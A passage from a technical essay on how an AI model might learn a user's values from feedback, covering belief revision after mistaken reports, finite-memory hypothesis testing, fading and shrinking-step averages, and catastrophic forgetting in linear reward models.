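The learner fails about 3% of the time when one rival starts above the true hypothesis, 20% with two, 46% with three and 68% with four. If the true hypothesis is equally likely to start in any of the five positions, the learner succeeds about 72% of the time, close to the simulated result.

For ten hypotheses, the same calculation gives success rates of about 40% for minimal revision and about 89% for conditioning. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk also found that adding hypotheses made the methods less successful. Five hypotheses are very few for a system that learns human values, so the simulations probably overstate how well minimal revision would work in practice.

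Papadamos and Gierasimczuk also studied anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on a recent piece of information. They regard minimal revision itself as a form of anchoring, because the learner considers only the most plausible hypotheses that fit the latest report. In their anchored version of minimal revision, whenever several hypotheses tie for most plausible, the learner picks one at random and moves it ahead of the others.

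The random choice improved minimal revision's results, and it helped more when the learner could make only a few revisions. In those tests, each learner began with a budget of up to 100 units, lost half of what remained at every revision, and stopped when less than one unit was left. Even the largest budget allowed only seven revisions, about half the number of reports in a typical test. Anchored learners did better than ordinary ones under this limit, and the gain was especially clear for minimal revision.

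The scoring partly explains this. A learner that ended with two hypotheses tied at the top failed the test, even if one of them was right, whereas a learner that picked one at random had an even chance of success. Whether an assistant should guess depends on what it does next. If it can't tell whether its user wants to be asked before it sends invoices, a tie at least gives it a reason to ask. Anchoring is also riskier under conditioning, because the learner deletes every hypothesis it doesn't pick and so can't reverse a wrong choice.

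### Errors that minimal revision cannot undo

These successes depend on the user's reports being true. Minimal revision can fail on fair streams, in which the user makes finitely many errors and later corrects each one. It can fail even when there are finitely many hypotheses and the stream includes disapprovals. Baccini and colleagues show this with four hypotheses that correspond to "speed only", "care only", "both" and "neither", all ranked equally at the start.

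Suppose the user wants only speed. The user mistakenly approves of careful work and then mistakenly disapproves of fast work. The user corrects the second mistake by approving of fast work, and every report after that is a disapproval of careful work. The learner ends with "speed only" and "neither" tied at the top. It can't choose between them, because both fit every further report.

In that example, one more approval of fast work would break the tie. On some other streams, no amount of repetition helps. The next table shows one, again for a user who wants only speed. Hypotheses in braces are tied.

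| Report | Ranking under minimal revision |
|---|---|
| Start | {speed only, care only, both, neither} |
| Approves of fast work | {both, speed only}, {care only, neither} |
| Approves of careful work (a slip) | both, speed only, {care only, neither} |
| Disapproves of fast work (a slip) | {care only, neither}, both, speed only |
| Disapproves of careful work | neither, care only, both, speed only |
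| Approves of fast work | both, neither, care only, speed only |
| Disapproves of careful work | neither, both, care only, speed only |

The user has now corrected both slips and keeps repeating the last two reports, which are true. Each approval of fast work moves the learner to "both", and each disapproval of careful work moves it back to "neither". It switches between these two wrong hypotheses forever, while the true one, "speed only", stays at the bottom of its ranking. The slips put "both" and "neither" above "speed only", and minimal revision preserves that order long after the user has corrected them.

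A single slip often does less damage. Suppose the learner has settled on the right hypothesis, and a slip ranks one wrong hypothesis above it. The next true report that contradicts the wrong hypothesis restores the right one, because it was second. The learner has trouble recovering when several slips have ranked different wrong hypotheses above the right one, and every true report fits at least one of them.

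### Starting again from the newest report

Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, compares ten revision methods by the rankings each can produce. Minimal and lexicographic revision can separate tied hypotheses but can never make them equally plausible again. Minimal revision therefore can't remove an ordering that came from a mistake, and it changes too little of the ranking at a time to guarantee repairing it.

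Full meet revision can discard all earlier evidence. Like minimal revision, it moves the most plausible hypotheses that fit the new report to the top, but it then ranks all the others equally. After the first report there are at most two groups, the top group and everything else. If a later report fits some of the top group, those hypotheses form the new top group. If it contradicts the whole top group, all the hypotheses that fit the report form the new top group, and the learner keeps nothing from the earlier evidence.

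On the stream that traps minimal revision, full meet revision reaches the right answer.

| Report | Top group under full meet revision |
|---|---|
| Start | speed only, care only, both, neither |
| Approves of fast work | both, speed only |
| Approves of careful work (a slip) | both |
| Disapproves of fast work (a slip) | care only, neither |
| Disapproves of careful work | neither |
| Approves of fast work | both, speed only |
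| Disapproves of careful work | speed only |

Every later report is true and fits "speed only", so the guess no longer changes.

Full meet revision identifies the true hypothesis from any starting order if there are finitely many hypotheses, the stream contains finitely many errors, and, for each wrong hypothesis, the user keeps returning to some true report that contradicts it. This follows from the definition of full meet revision. Liberatore doesn't study whether the method finds the truth in the long run.

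To prove this, consider the learner after the last error, once it has processed at least one report. There are two possibilities.

- If the true hypothesis is in the top group, it stays there, because it fits every further report. Each wrong hypothesis in the group drops out when a report that contradicts it arrives, and none can return while the true one is there. Since there are finitely many, the true hypothesis is eventually alone.
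- If the true hypothesis isn't in the top group, every member of the group is wrong. The group can only shrink until a report contradicts all its remaining members, which must happen eventually because the reports against them keep returning. The learner then moves to all the hypotheses that fit this report. The true hypothesis is among them, so the first case now applies.

With n ≥ 2 hypotheses, the top group changes at most 2n − 3 times after this point, but there is no general limit on how long those changes take. A user who goes through all the reports in a fixed order might have to do so twice, once before the learner drops its wrong guesses and again before it singles out the right one.

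If every observation has a negation, the condition about repeated contradictions holds on any stream that is recurring apart from its errors. Under the same conditions, a single false report is enough to make conditioning fail. Full meet revision narrows its top group of hypotheses as conditioning does, as long as some hypothesis in the group fits each report. Unlike conditioning, it starts again when none of them fits.

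It also needs little more space than conditioning, since the learner only has to record whether each hypothesis is in the top group.

However, each contradiction can erase much of what the learner knew. Suppose there are ten kinds of work, and the learner has correctly identified which of them the user approves of. The user then approves of careful work by mistake. The new top group contains all 512 hypotheses that include an approval of careful work, so the learner has lost what it knew about the other nine kinds. Even if the user corrects the slip immediately, the learner only moves to the other 512 hypotheses, and the user has to repeat the other nine verdicts. With lexicographic revision, the correction alone would restore what the learner knew.

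If a user says only once what to do in a medical emergency, and later accidentally contradicts an earlier statement about the style of an email, full meet revision could discard the emergency instruction. It cannot recover the instruction if the subject never comes up again. An assistant using this method would need either to store such instructions separately or to ask about them again after every contradiction.

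The proof also depends on having finitely many hypotheses. In the example of daily drafts with at most two exceptions, full meet revision can start with "no exceptions" ranked first. When the user wants a careful draft on day 3, the learner moves to all the hypotheses that include that exception. These include hypotheses with a second exception on day 4, on day 5, and so on without end. If day 3 was the only exception, the learner never settles on "day 3 only", even if the user keeps repeating the earlier reports. Full meet revision retains the day 3 exception, which minimal revision lost when a second one arrived, but the learner can no longer predict that the remaining drafts should be fast.

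## Noisy judgements and a fixed amount of memory

Full meet revision and lexicographic revision recover from errors only if the errors eventually stop, and real users never stop making them. Suppose a user prefers careful drafts to fast ones but, when shown one of each, picks the careful draft only 60% of the time. Each choice is independent. The assistant has two hypotheses: the user prefers careful drafts and picks them 60% of the time, or the user prefers fast drafts and picks careful ones 40% of the time. Both hypotheses allow every finite sequence of choices, so no such sequence can refute either.

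When judgements are noisy, a user who prefers careful drafts could by chance pick the fast one every time, and no learner would then find the true preference. So a learner now counts as identifying the preference if, with probability one, its guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

### What a running count preserves

Suppose the user picks the careful draft with probability p. A particular sequence of n choices, a of them careful, has probability pᵃ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵃ, whatever the order. If six of ten choices were careful, there are 210 possible orders, and given the count, each has probability 1/210 for every value of p. The count is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that once it is known, the rest of the data has the same probabilities under every hypothesis. The assistant can delete the ten choices and keep only "6 of 10" without losing any information about p.

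To decide between 60% and 40%, the assistant needs only the lead d, the number of careful choices minus the number of fast ones. If it considered both hypotheses equally likely at first, the odds in favour of "prefers careful" are

(0.6/0.4)ᵈ = 1.5ᵈ.

A lead of 20 gives odds of about 3,325 to 1, whether the choices split 60 to 40 or 510 to 490. A learner that guesses whichever kind of draft is ahead quickly settles on one answer. After 100 choices, there is about a 4% chance that the careful drafts will ever again be level or behind, and that chance falls towards zero as choices accumulate.

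The learner can also keep an average. If xₙ is 1 for a careful choice and 0 for a fast one, the average after n choices is

uₙ = uₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − uₙ₋₁)/n.

By the law of large numbers, uₙ converges to p, which also gives the strength of the preference under the Bradley–Terry model.

The count needs more digits as choices accumulate. After a million choices the lead is about 200,000, which takes 18 binary digits, and each doubling of the number of choices adds another. This hardly matters in practice for one preference, because a user who made a choice every second would take 585 billion years to fill a 64-bit counter. Rounding an average can cause trouble sooner. If the learner stores uₙ to three decimal places, then after 2,000 choices every correction is smaller than 0.0005 and rounds to zero. The average then stays fixed, even if it is on the wrong side of one half.

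### A counter with five states

How well can a learner do if its memory never grows? Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, answered this exactly for a choice between two hypotheses. Their learner has m possible memory states. After each observation it moves to a new state,

Tₙ = f(Tₙ₋₁, Xₙ),

where Xₙ is the observation and f is a fixed rule, which may include coin tosses. Each state has a guess attached to it. The error is the long-run proportion of the time that the guess is wrong. For the 60% and 40% hypotheses with equal prior probabilities, their general formula reduces to a lowest possible error of

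1 / (1 + 1.5ᵐ⁻¹).

| Memory states | Lowest possible long-run error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.045% |
| 35 | about one in a million |

With two states, the learner can do no better than follow the latest choice. Adding states never brings the error to zero, but it reduces the error so quickly that six bits of memory, which allow 64 states, are ample for this one question.

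What the states represent matters much more than how many there are. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, point out that storing the observations themselves is wasteful. A learner that keeps the last ten choices needs 1,024 states. If it guesses by majority and breaks ties with a coin toss, it is wrong about 27% of the time, while a suitable ten-state counter is wrong only 2.5% of the time.

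That counter is a row of states. A careful choice by the user moves the learner up one state, and a fast choice moves it down one. The learner stays where it is after a careful choice at the top or a fast choice at the bottom. Hellman and Cover improved the counter by making the two end states sticky, so that a fast choice at the top or a careful choice at the bottom moves the learner only with a small probability δ.

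In the long run, the learner moves from each state to the one above as often as it moves back. If the user prefers careful drafts, the learner moves up from a middle state with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. Leaving δ aside, it therefore spends 1.5 times as long in each state as in the one below. With five states, the top is four steps above the bottom, so the learner spends 1.5⁴, or about 5.06, times as long at the top as at the bottom. The factor δ increases the time spent at both ends by the same proportion, so it does not change this ratio. As δ approaches zero, the learner spends almost no time in the middle states, and its error approaches 1/(1 + 5.06), or 16.5%.

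| Chance δ of leaving an end on a contrary choice | Error with five states |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary counter) | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.7% |
| 0 (starting in the middle) | 30.8% |

The last row shows why δ has to stay above zero. At zero, the learner keeps the first verdict it reaches, even if it is wrong. No single value of δ is best, since any positive value could be smaller. With δ = 0.01, the learner typically holds the right verdict for about 2,000 choices, switches to the wrong one, and needs about 400 more to return. A smaller δ makes both periods longer. If the user will make only n choices, the best δ shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln n)/n, according to *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata* (Samaniego, 1975).

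### Why no other rule does better

No other use of five states can beat the counter, crude as it looks. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) sets out Hellman and Cover's proof. For each state, let λ be the share of time the learner spends there if the user prefers fast drafts, divided by its share if the user prefers careful ones. A good learner needs some states with a very low λ, where it can safely guess "careful", and some with a very high λ.

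1. Rank the states by λ and cut the ranking between two neighbours. Under either hypothesis, the learner crosses the cut equally often in each direction in the long run.
2. Any single choice is at most 1.5 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. The same is therefore true of any move between two given states.
3. If λ rose by more than 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 across the cut, the crossings could not balance under both hypotheses. From the lowest state to the highest, λ can therefore grow by at most 2.25ᵐ⁻¹.
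4. Suppose the learner's error is e under each hypothesis. It guesses "careful" for a share e of the time if the user prefers fast drafts, and 1 − e if the user prefers careful ones. Some state must then have a λ of at most e/(1 − e), and by the same reasoning another must have at least (1 − e)/e.
5. The ratio of these two values is ((1 − e)/e)², which can't exceed 2.25ᵐ⁻¹. Solving for e gives the bound.

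The proof assumes that the learner can move from any memory state to any other. A learner that can become trapped in part of its memory does no better than the best learner with one fewer state.

Prior beliefs can make a small memory useless. If 90% of users prefer careful drafts, a learner with two or three memory states does best by ignoring the user's choices and always guessing "careful", which is wrong for 10% of users. A fourth state lets it use the evidence, but the lowest possible error rate is still 9.9%.

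The coin tosses also matter, especially when one kind of feedback is rare. Suppose the assistant has to work out whether a user objects to 10% of its drafts or to 1%. An ordinary five-state counter that moves up on each objection spends most of its time in the bottom state in either case, and the best guesses based on its state are wrong about 45% of the time. Hellman and Cover's version can reduce the long-run error to 0.8%, but only if the learner is about 800,000 times less likely to leave the top state on a draft without an objection than to leave the bottom state on an objection. The user might have to read millions of drafts before the learner reached that error rate.

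Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, prove that there is no limit to how much memory coin tosses can save across different problems. On some problems, a learner with two states and coin tosses is almost always right, while one without coin tosses does little better than chance even with a million states. But for any one problem, Hellman (1972) shows in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the missing randomness, however large the memory. For the 60% and 40% hypotheses, a learner without coin tosses can wait for a long unbroken run of careful or fast choices and adopt the verdict of whichever run comes first. By Berg and colleagues' formula, when the memory is large, this takes about twice as many states as the sticky counter for the same error, which is one extra bit.

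Real choices vary in reliability and can depend on earlier ones. A user may be tired on Fridays, or may choose less carefully after a run of good drafts. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) lets an adversary set the probabilities for each observation, within fixed limits, after seeing the learner's past states. In the drafts example, its result means that the error bound stays at 16.5%, and the five-state counter still approaches it, as long as the user's chance of picking the preferred draft never falls below 60%. If the chance can fall to 55%, the bound rises to 31%, and if it can fall to 50%, the choices may contain no information.

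### Rules that follow a clock

In 1969, a year before his paper with Hellman, Cover showed that four states are enough to bring the error to zero. The two results are compatible because the 1969 rule changes with time.

A version of Cover's rule for the drafts example works in stages. In stage k, the learner goes through 2ᵏ pairs of blocks, where each block is k choices long. If every choice in the first block of a pair is careful, the learner sets its guess to "careful". If every choice in the second block is fast, it sets its guess to "fast". It stores one bit for the current guess and one for whether all the choices so far in the current block have been of the required kind, which makes four states.

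If the user prefers careful drafts, a block of k choices is all careful with probability 0.6ᵏ, so stage k contains on average 2ᵏ × 0.6ᵏ = 1.2ᵏ all-careful blocks, which grows without limit. The average number of all-fast blocks in stage k is 2ᵏ × 0.4ᵏ = 0.8ᵏ, which sums to only 4 over all stages. With probability one, the learner therefore sees infinitely many all-careful blocks but only finitely many all-fast ones. The first all-careful block after the last all-fast one sets the guess to "careful", and the guess never changes again.

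To follow this rule, the learner needs a clock to track which stage and block it is in. A similar rule in Hirschler and Cover's *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (1975) requires "knowledge of the index n of the current observation". A clock that counts to n takes about log₂ n bits, as much as the running count. Hirschler and Cover show that if the clock is not counted as memory, eight states are enough to determine whether p is rational, apart from a negligible set of irrational values. Koplowitz later reduced Cover's four states to three, and showed that M hypotheses need M + 1 states.

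Unlike a count, a clock contains no information about the user, which could matter to a developer. If the system already logs how many rounds of feedback it has processed, the learner needs only two bits derived from the user's choices.

Learning under this schedule is slow. The expected number of future wrong switches doesn't fall below 0.05 until the end of stage 20, after about 80 million choices. A learner that keeps a running count is similarly reliable after about 100 choices.

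### Averages that fade

Many practical systems keep an average in which old evidence gradually loses weight. At each step, the learner multiplies the old average by a factor f between 0 and 1 and adds the new choice with the remaining weight:

uₙ = f uₙ₋₁ + (1 − f)xₙ.

A choice made k steps ago then has weight (1 − f)fᵏ. Each choice has variance p(1 − p), and the variances of independent terms add up after one squares their weights. The long-run variance of the average is therefore

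p(1 − p)(1 − f)²(1 + f² + f⁴ + …) = p(1 − p)(1 − f)²/(1 − f²) = p(1 − p)(1 − f)/(1 + f).

An ordinary average of N choices has variance p(1 − p)/N, so however long the learner continues, the fading average is only as precise as an ordinary average of (1 + f)/(1 − f) choices.

| f | Equivalent number of choices | Standard deviation when p = 0.6 | Share of time below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.11 | about 19% |
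| 0.99 | 199 | 0.035 | about 0.2% |

If the learner guesses "careful" whenever the average is above one half, it never settles on an answer. With f = 0.9 and an average of 0.6, two fast choices in a row are enough to reverse the guess. With f = 0.99, the average crosses below one half only about once in 2,000 choices, but these crossings never stop. A run of 69 fast choices would bring the average below one half from any starting point, and although such a run is extremely unlikely at any given time, it happens infinitely often in an endless stream.

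These reversals happen because the learner checks only whether uₙ is above one half, which depends almost entirely on the latest choices. They would happen even if the learner had unlimited space. With f = 1/2 and a starting value of zero, the binary digits of uₙ are exactly the user's choices, newest first, so a learner that could store every digit would have the whole record. Once a computer rounds the number, the older choices are lost as well.

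A learner with a fixed number of states can match the fading average. In their survey, Berg and colleagues describe a method that uses an imaginary window of 199 past choices, in which each new choice replaces one at random. The learner stores only how many of the 199 choices are careful, because that number determines the chance that the replaced choice is a careful one. This takes 200 states, and the long-run variance is p(1 − p)/199, the same as for the fading average with f = 0.99.

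Leighton and Rivest proved that no learner with S states can estimate p with a mean squared error that shrinks faster than in proportion to 1/S. The typical error therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√S, while the chance of choosing wrongly between two fixed rates falls exponentially with S. This is why learning how strongly a user prefers careful drafts takes far more states than learning which kind of draft they prefer. The memory needed is still small in bits, since estimating p with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes about 2,400 states, or 12 bits.

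### Steps that shrink

The running average and the fading average are two cases of one rule,

uₙ = uₙ₋₁ + aₙ(xₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where aₙ is the step size. The running average uses aₙ = 1/n, and the fading average uses the constant 1 − f. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied rules of this kind for a more general problem, finding the point where an unknown function crosses a target value when one can observe the function only with noise. Two conditions on the step sizes ensure that the learner converges: the steps must add up to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum.

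The weight that the average at a late step N still has at a later step n is the product of all the factors 1 − aₖ in between. This product goes to zero exactly when the steps add up to infinity, and the effect of a bad start then vanishes. The noise added after step N has a variance of at most p(1 − p) times the sum of the later squared steps. If the squares have a finite sum, a large enough N makes this bound as small as one likes. When both conditions hold, the average therefore converges to p, and with p at 0.6 it eventually stays above one half.

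| Step size | Sum of steps | Sum of squares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | infinite | infinite | the verdict keeps reversing |
| 1/n | infinite | finite | the average converges to p |
| 1/n² | finite | finite | the first choice determines the verdict forever |

In the last row, the first step is 1, so the average starts at the user's first choice. After n choices, that choice still has weight (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)…(1 − 1/n²) = (n + 1)/(2n), which is always more than one half. If the user picks a fast draft first, which happens 40% of the time, no later evidence can bring the average up to one half. The learner has enough memory to store a better answer, but its steps shrink too quickly for it to get there.

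Like Cover's rule, a shrinking step restores identification because the learner tracks how much time has passed. It has to store n or the current step size, and either one needs more digits over time. A developer may still choose a constant step so that the learner can follow a user's changing preferences.

### When preferences share a memory

Noise alone does not require much memory. A thousand separate preferences of the 60% kind, each with its own 35-state counter, fit into 750 bytes. Memory can become a serious limit when the evidence can't be reduced to a separate small count for each preference.

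Ran Raz proved an extreme case, which Berg and colleagues explain in their survey. In a version about drafts, each draft has or lacks each of 1,000 features at random, and the user has a hidden list of features that matter. The user approves of a draft exactly when it has an odd number of the features on the list. The verdicts contain no noise, and the list fits into 1,000 bits. A learner that can store about a million bits needs only a little over 1,000 drafts, because it can treat each verdict as an equation and solve the equations together. Raz's theorem implies that a learner with less than 40,000 bits needs at least 2⁴⁰ drafts, or about a trillion.

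Nobody's values work like this, but Raz later extended the result to a large class of learning problems. It shows that even when the answer is short, the evidence needed to reach it may not have a short summary. Rereading the same feedback doesn't generally remove the difficulty, since *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model* (2026) reports strong trade-offs between memory and data for learners that make several passes. Choosing the questions can help much more. If the assistant could show the user a draft with just one of the features, the user's verdict would show whether that feature was on the list, and 1,000 such drafts would identify the whole list with 1,000 bits of memory.

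An assistant usually chooses what to show, but it may not be able to adjust after every reply. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) considers a learner that repeatedly picks among K options with noisy rewards. The goal is to lose as little as possible compared with always picking the best option. The learner plans each batch of picks in advance and carries only W bits from one batch to the next. Over B batches it can therefore carry at most BW bits about which options are good, but doing nearly as well as possible requires a number of bits proportional to K. With 1,000 options and 20 bits of memory, the learner needs on the order of 50 batches, however much feedback each one contains.

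## A linear reward model fitted to one batch of feedback at a time

Developers don't usually keep a separate counter for each preference. They train a reward model in which all the preferences share one set of weights, so a change made for one kind of draft can alter the scores of others. The simplest such model scores a draft by a weighted sum of its features,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

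where xᵢ is the amount of feature i in the draft and the weight wᵢ is how much the user values it. A value hypothesis is then a list of d weights.

Suppose feature 1 is speed, feature 2 is care, and the user values them equally, with true weights (1, 1). The ratings contain no errors. Batch A, from March, is one draft with features (1, 0) and a rating of 1. Batch B, from June, is one draft with features (0.707, 0.707) and a rating of 1.414. A learner with both batches has two equations, w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 2, whose only solution is (1, 1). Comparisons would also give linear equations, because under the Bradley–Terry model exact choice frequencies determine the difference between two scores.

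Now suppose the learner starts at (0, 0), fits A exactly, deletes it, and then fits B exactly, starting from its current weights. Its weights move to (1, 0) and then to (1.5, 0.5). The model now predicts the June rating correctly, but it scores the March draft at 1.5 instead of 1 and weights speed three times as heavily as care. Given one draft with a unit of speed and another with one and a half units of care, it scores the fast one higher, while the user would prefer the careful one.

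### Each fit is a projection

Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits batch B, but the learner ends at (1.5, 0.5) because gradient descent changes the weights only in the direction of the features in the batch. On B, it raises both weights by the same amount until they add up to 2. That direction is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so the learner arrives at the solution nearest to its starting point.

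Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use this fact to analyse any sequence of batches that a single set of weights w* can fit. If gradient descent runs to convergence on each batch, then

wₜ − w* = Pₜ(wₜ₋₁ − w*),

where the projection Pₜ removes the part of the error that lies along the features of batch t and leaves the rest. The distance to the true weights therefore never grows. In the example it falls from 1.41 to 1 after A, and to 0.71 after B. The learner gets closer to the truth overall while losing something it had exactly right, the weight for speed.

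How much the model loses depends on the overlap between the batches. The dot product of the features of A and B is 0.707, and before the June fit the model's score for B was too low by 0.707. Multiplying these two numbers gives 0.5, exactly the error that the June fit introduces on A. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) shows that forgetting can be calculated in advance this way whenever the model is linear in the weights being trained, as when a developer trains only the final layer of a frozen network. When all the weights of a network change, the calculation is only a local approximation.

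If the two drafts had features at right angles, the overlap would be zero and the June fit would not change the March score. If they had the same features, there would be nothing to correct in June. The damage is greatest at 45 degrees, the angle in the example. The order also matters, because a learner that fits B first goes straight from (0, 0) to the true weights, (1, 1), which happen to lie in the direction of B's features.

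### When old batches return

If A never returns, the weights stay at (1.5, 0.5), because fitting B again doesn't change them. If A and B alternate, the weights approach their true values.

| Fit | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | −1 | −1.41 |
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | −0.71 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0 | −0.35 |
| B | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0 |
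| A | (1, 0.75) | 0 | −0.18 |
| B | (1.125, 0.875) | 0.125 | 0 |

The error halves in each cycle, but the weights never become exactly (1, 1). For hypotheses made of real numbers, identification in the limit therefore has to mean that the hypothesis eventually stays within any distance of the truth, however small, that one chooses.

The weights converge to the true weights even without a regular cycle, as long as there are finitely many batches, each keeps returning, and together they determine the weights. The distance to the true weights never grows, so it approaches some limit ρ, and the weights repeatedly come arbitrarily close to some point u at distance ρ. Suppose u failed to fit one of the batches. Batches that u fits can't move the weights farther from u, so the weights are still close to u when a batch that u doesn't fit arrives. Fitting that batch would bring them closer to the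 true weights than ρ, which is impossible. So u fits every batch, which means u is the true set of weights and ρ is zero.

A recurring stream thus repairs overwriting here, as it did for the learner that keeps only its latest guess. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, call the need to revisit old tasks a natural consequence of storing only the previous model. They also give a case in which the learner knows how much A and B overlap and can therefore overshoot on B deliberately. In this example, it takes a step twice as long, which moves the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The learner then needs A to return only once to reach exactly (1, 1).

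Convergence can be very slow when the batches resemble each other. If the angle between two batches is θ, the error is multiplied by cos²θ each cycle. Suppose B's draft is one degree away from A's, with features (0.9998, 0.0175). After 1,000 cycles, the model's scores for both drafts are within 0.013 of the user's ratings, but its weight on care is 0.26 instead of 1. A developer who tested the model on the old batches would find almost no error, and would see the mistake only on a new draft in which care varies separately from speed.

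Results about forgetting therefore don't necessarily show whether a learner has identified someone's values. Evron and colleagues measure forgetting by the average squared error on the batches seen so far. For two alternating batches and true weights of length 1, they prove that forgetting is at most about 1/(2ek) after k fits, where e ≈ 2.718, whatever the angle between the batches. No such general bound exists for the distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

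### The worst case when each batch comes once

Without repetition, the learner can forget almost everything. Suppose 100 more single-draft batches follow A, and their features turn from pure speed to pure care in steps of 0.9 degrees. Each batch is so similar to the one before that fitting it hardly reduces the distance to the true weights. But the error turns with the features, and after the last batch the weights are about (1.99, 1). The weight for speed, which was exactly right after the first batch, is now almost double the true value. The learner's error on the March draft is about as large as it was before any training, although every rating was correct and any two would have been enough to work out both weights.

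Evron and colleagues prove that a model fitted this way can lose its fit to nearly all the earlier batches. In their construction, most batches lie close to the first one and almost at right angles to the last. As the number of batches grows, the average squared error on them approaches 1, the maximum on their scale. A single set of true weights still fits all the ratings, so the error comes entirely from fitting the batches one at a time.

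### How fast repetition helps

For T ≥ 3 batches in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues prove that the worst-case forgetting after k fits is at least T²/(24ek), and at most the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k), where r is the largest number of independent ratings in any batch. With ten batches, 1,000 weights and a million fits, the upper bound is about 0.05. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (2026) shows that the weights themselves can converge arbitrarily slowly in a cycle. (The Kaczmarz method, from 1937, solves a system of equations by projecting onto one of them at a time, which is what the learner does with its ratings.)

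Random order gives better guarantees. If each batch is drawn at random from the T batches, the expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is now the average number of independent ratings per batch. This bound doesn't depend on T, but it still grows with the number of weights, so it is useless for very large models. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) removed that dependence, but with a slower rate of 1/k^(1/4). Dereziński and Dong (2026) improved the rate to 1/k^(3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, and then to 1/k in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. Schliserman and Koren (2026) also reached 1/k in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, with a simpler argument that also covers longer steps. Ignoring constants, the three rates give errors of 0.1,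 0.001 and 0.0001 after 10,000 fits.

No learner can beat a worst-case rate of 1/k, even if it stores every rating. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, attribute this limit to batches that haven't been drawn yet. With k batches about unrelated features, about 37% of them have never appeared after k random draws, and no learner could know the weights they concern. So when batches arrive in random order, fitting one at a time increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor compared with keeping every rating. The difference can be much larger on an easy problem, since a learner with the full record solves the two-batch example exactly after two ratings.

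Levinstein and colleagues study a common remedy, a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. At each step the learner minimises

½‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²,

where X holds the features in the current batch and y the ratings. For a single draft with features of length 1, the learner then goes only 1/(1 + λ) of the way to the projection. Levinstein and colleagues obtain a rate of (log k)/k with a fixed λ of ln k − 1, which for 1,000 planned fits means going about 14% of the way each time. A penalty that increases over time gives 1/k. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a penalty.

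In 2025 these guarantees were far better than any known for plain fitting, but the 2026 proofs give plain fitting the same 1/k rate. The penalty also can't replace a missing batch. If the weights are at (1, 0) and only batch B returns from then on, they still move to (1.5, 0.5) for any fixed λ, but in smaller steps.

A developer who controls the order of batches can choose it strategically, for instance by always picking the batch most unlike the last. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) finds that such orders can fail, but are guaranteed to converge if batches may repeat. Another improvement that takes little computation is to store the running average of all the weights so far. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) proves that, for models that sort items into two classes, averaged weights have forgetting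 rates of 1/k in random order and T²/k in a cycle. Such classification is closer to learning from noiseless choices than from ratings. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) shows that training in a cyclic order also converges for a class of deep networks.

All these guarantees assume that one set of weights fits every batch. With noisy ratings and a constant step size, Schliserman and Koren's bound contains an extra term that doesn't shrink with more fits. Like the fading average, the weights keep changing to fit the latest errors.

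### Keeping a matrix and a vector instead of the data

A linear learner can avoid all this forgetting without storing individual ratings. It keeps a matrix H and a vector q, and for each rating y of a draft with features x, it adds xxᵀ to H and yx to q. The entry in row i and column j of H is then the sum of feature i times feature j over all drafts so far. The weights w that minimize the total squared error on the whole record solve Hw = q.

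In the example, batch A puts a 1 in the top left corner of H and makes q equal to (1, 0). Batch B adds 0.5 to every entry of H and (1, 1) to q. The equations become

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 2 and 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1,

and their solution is (1, 1). The learner has the right answer after seeing each batch once, in either order.

This method is called recursive least squares. *The Projector Forgets Too* (2026) proves that a version that merges layers of a network gives exactly the same result as fitting all the batches together. The paper describes the stored matrices as sufficient statistics. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, prove more generally that exact Bayesian updating doesn't forget. Recursive least squares is exact Bayesian updating for a linear model with normally distributed errors and weights.

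One can also write the method as a correction to the latest weights, as *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) does:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + Pₜ₋₁xₜ(yₜ − xₜᵀwₜ₋₁) / (1 + xₜᵀPₜ₋₁xₜ).

To get P, we add a small constant to the diagonal of H and invert the result. Plain fitting corrects the weights in the direction of x, while recursive least squares corrects them in the direction of Px, which is small wherever earlier ratings have already determined the weights. After batch A, P allows almost no change in the weight for speed, so the June correction goes almost entirely to care, and the weights move from (1, 0) to very nearly (1, 1).

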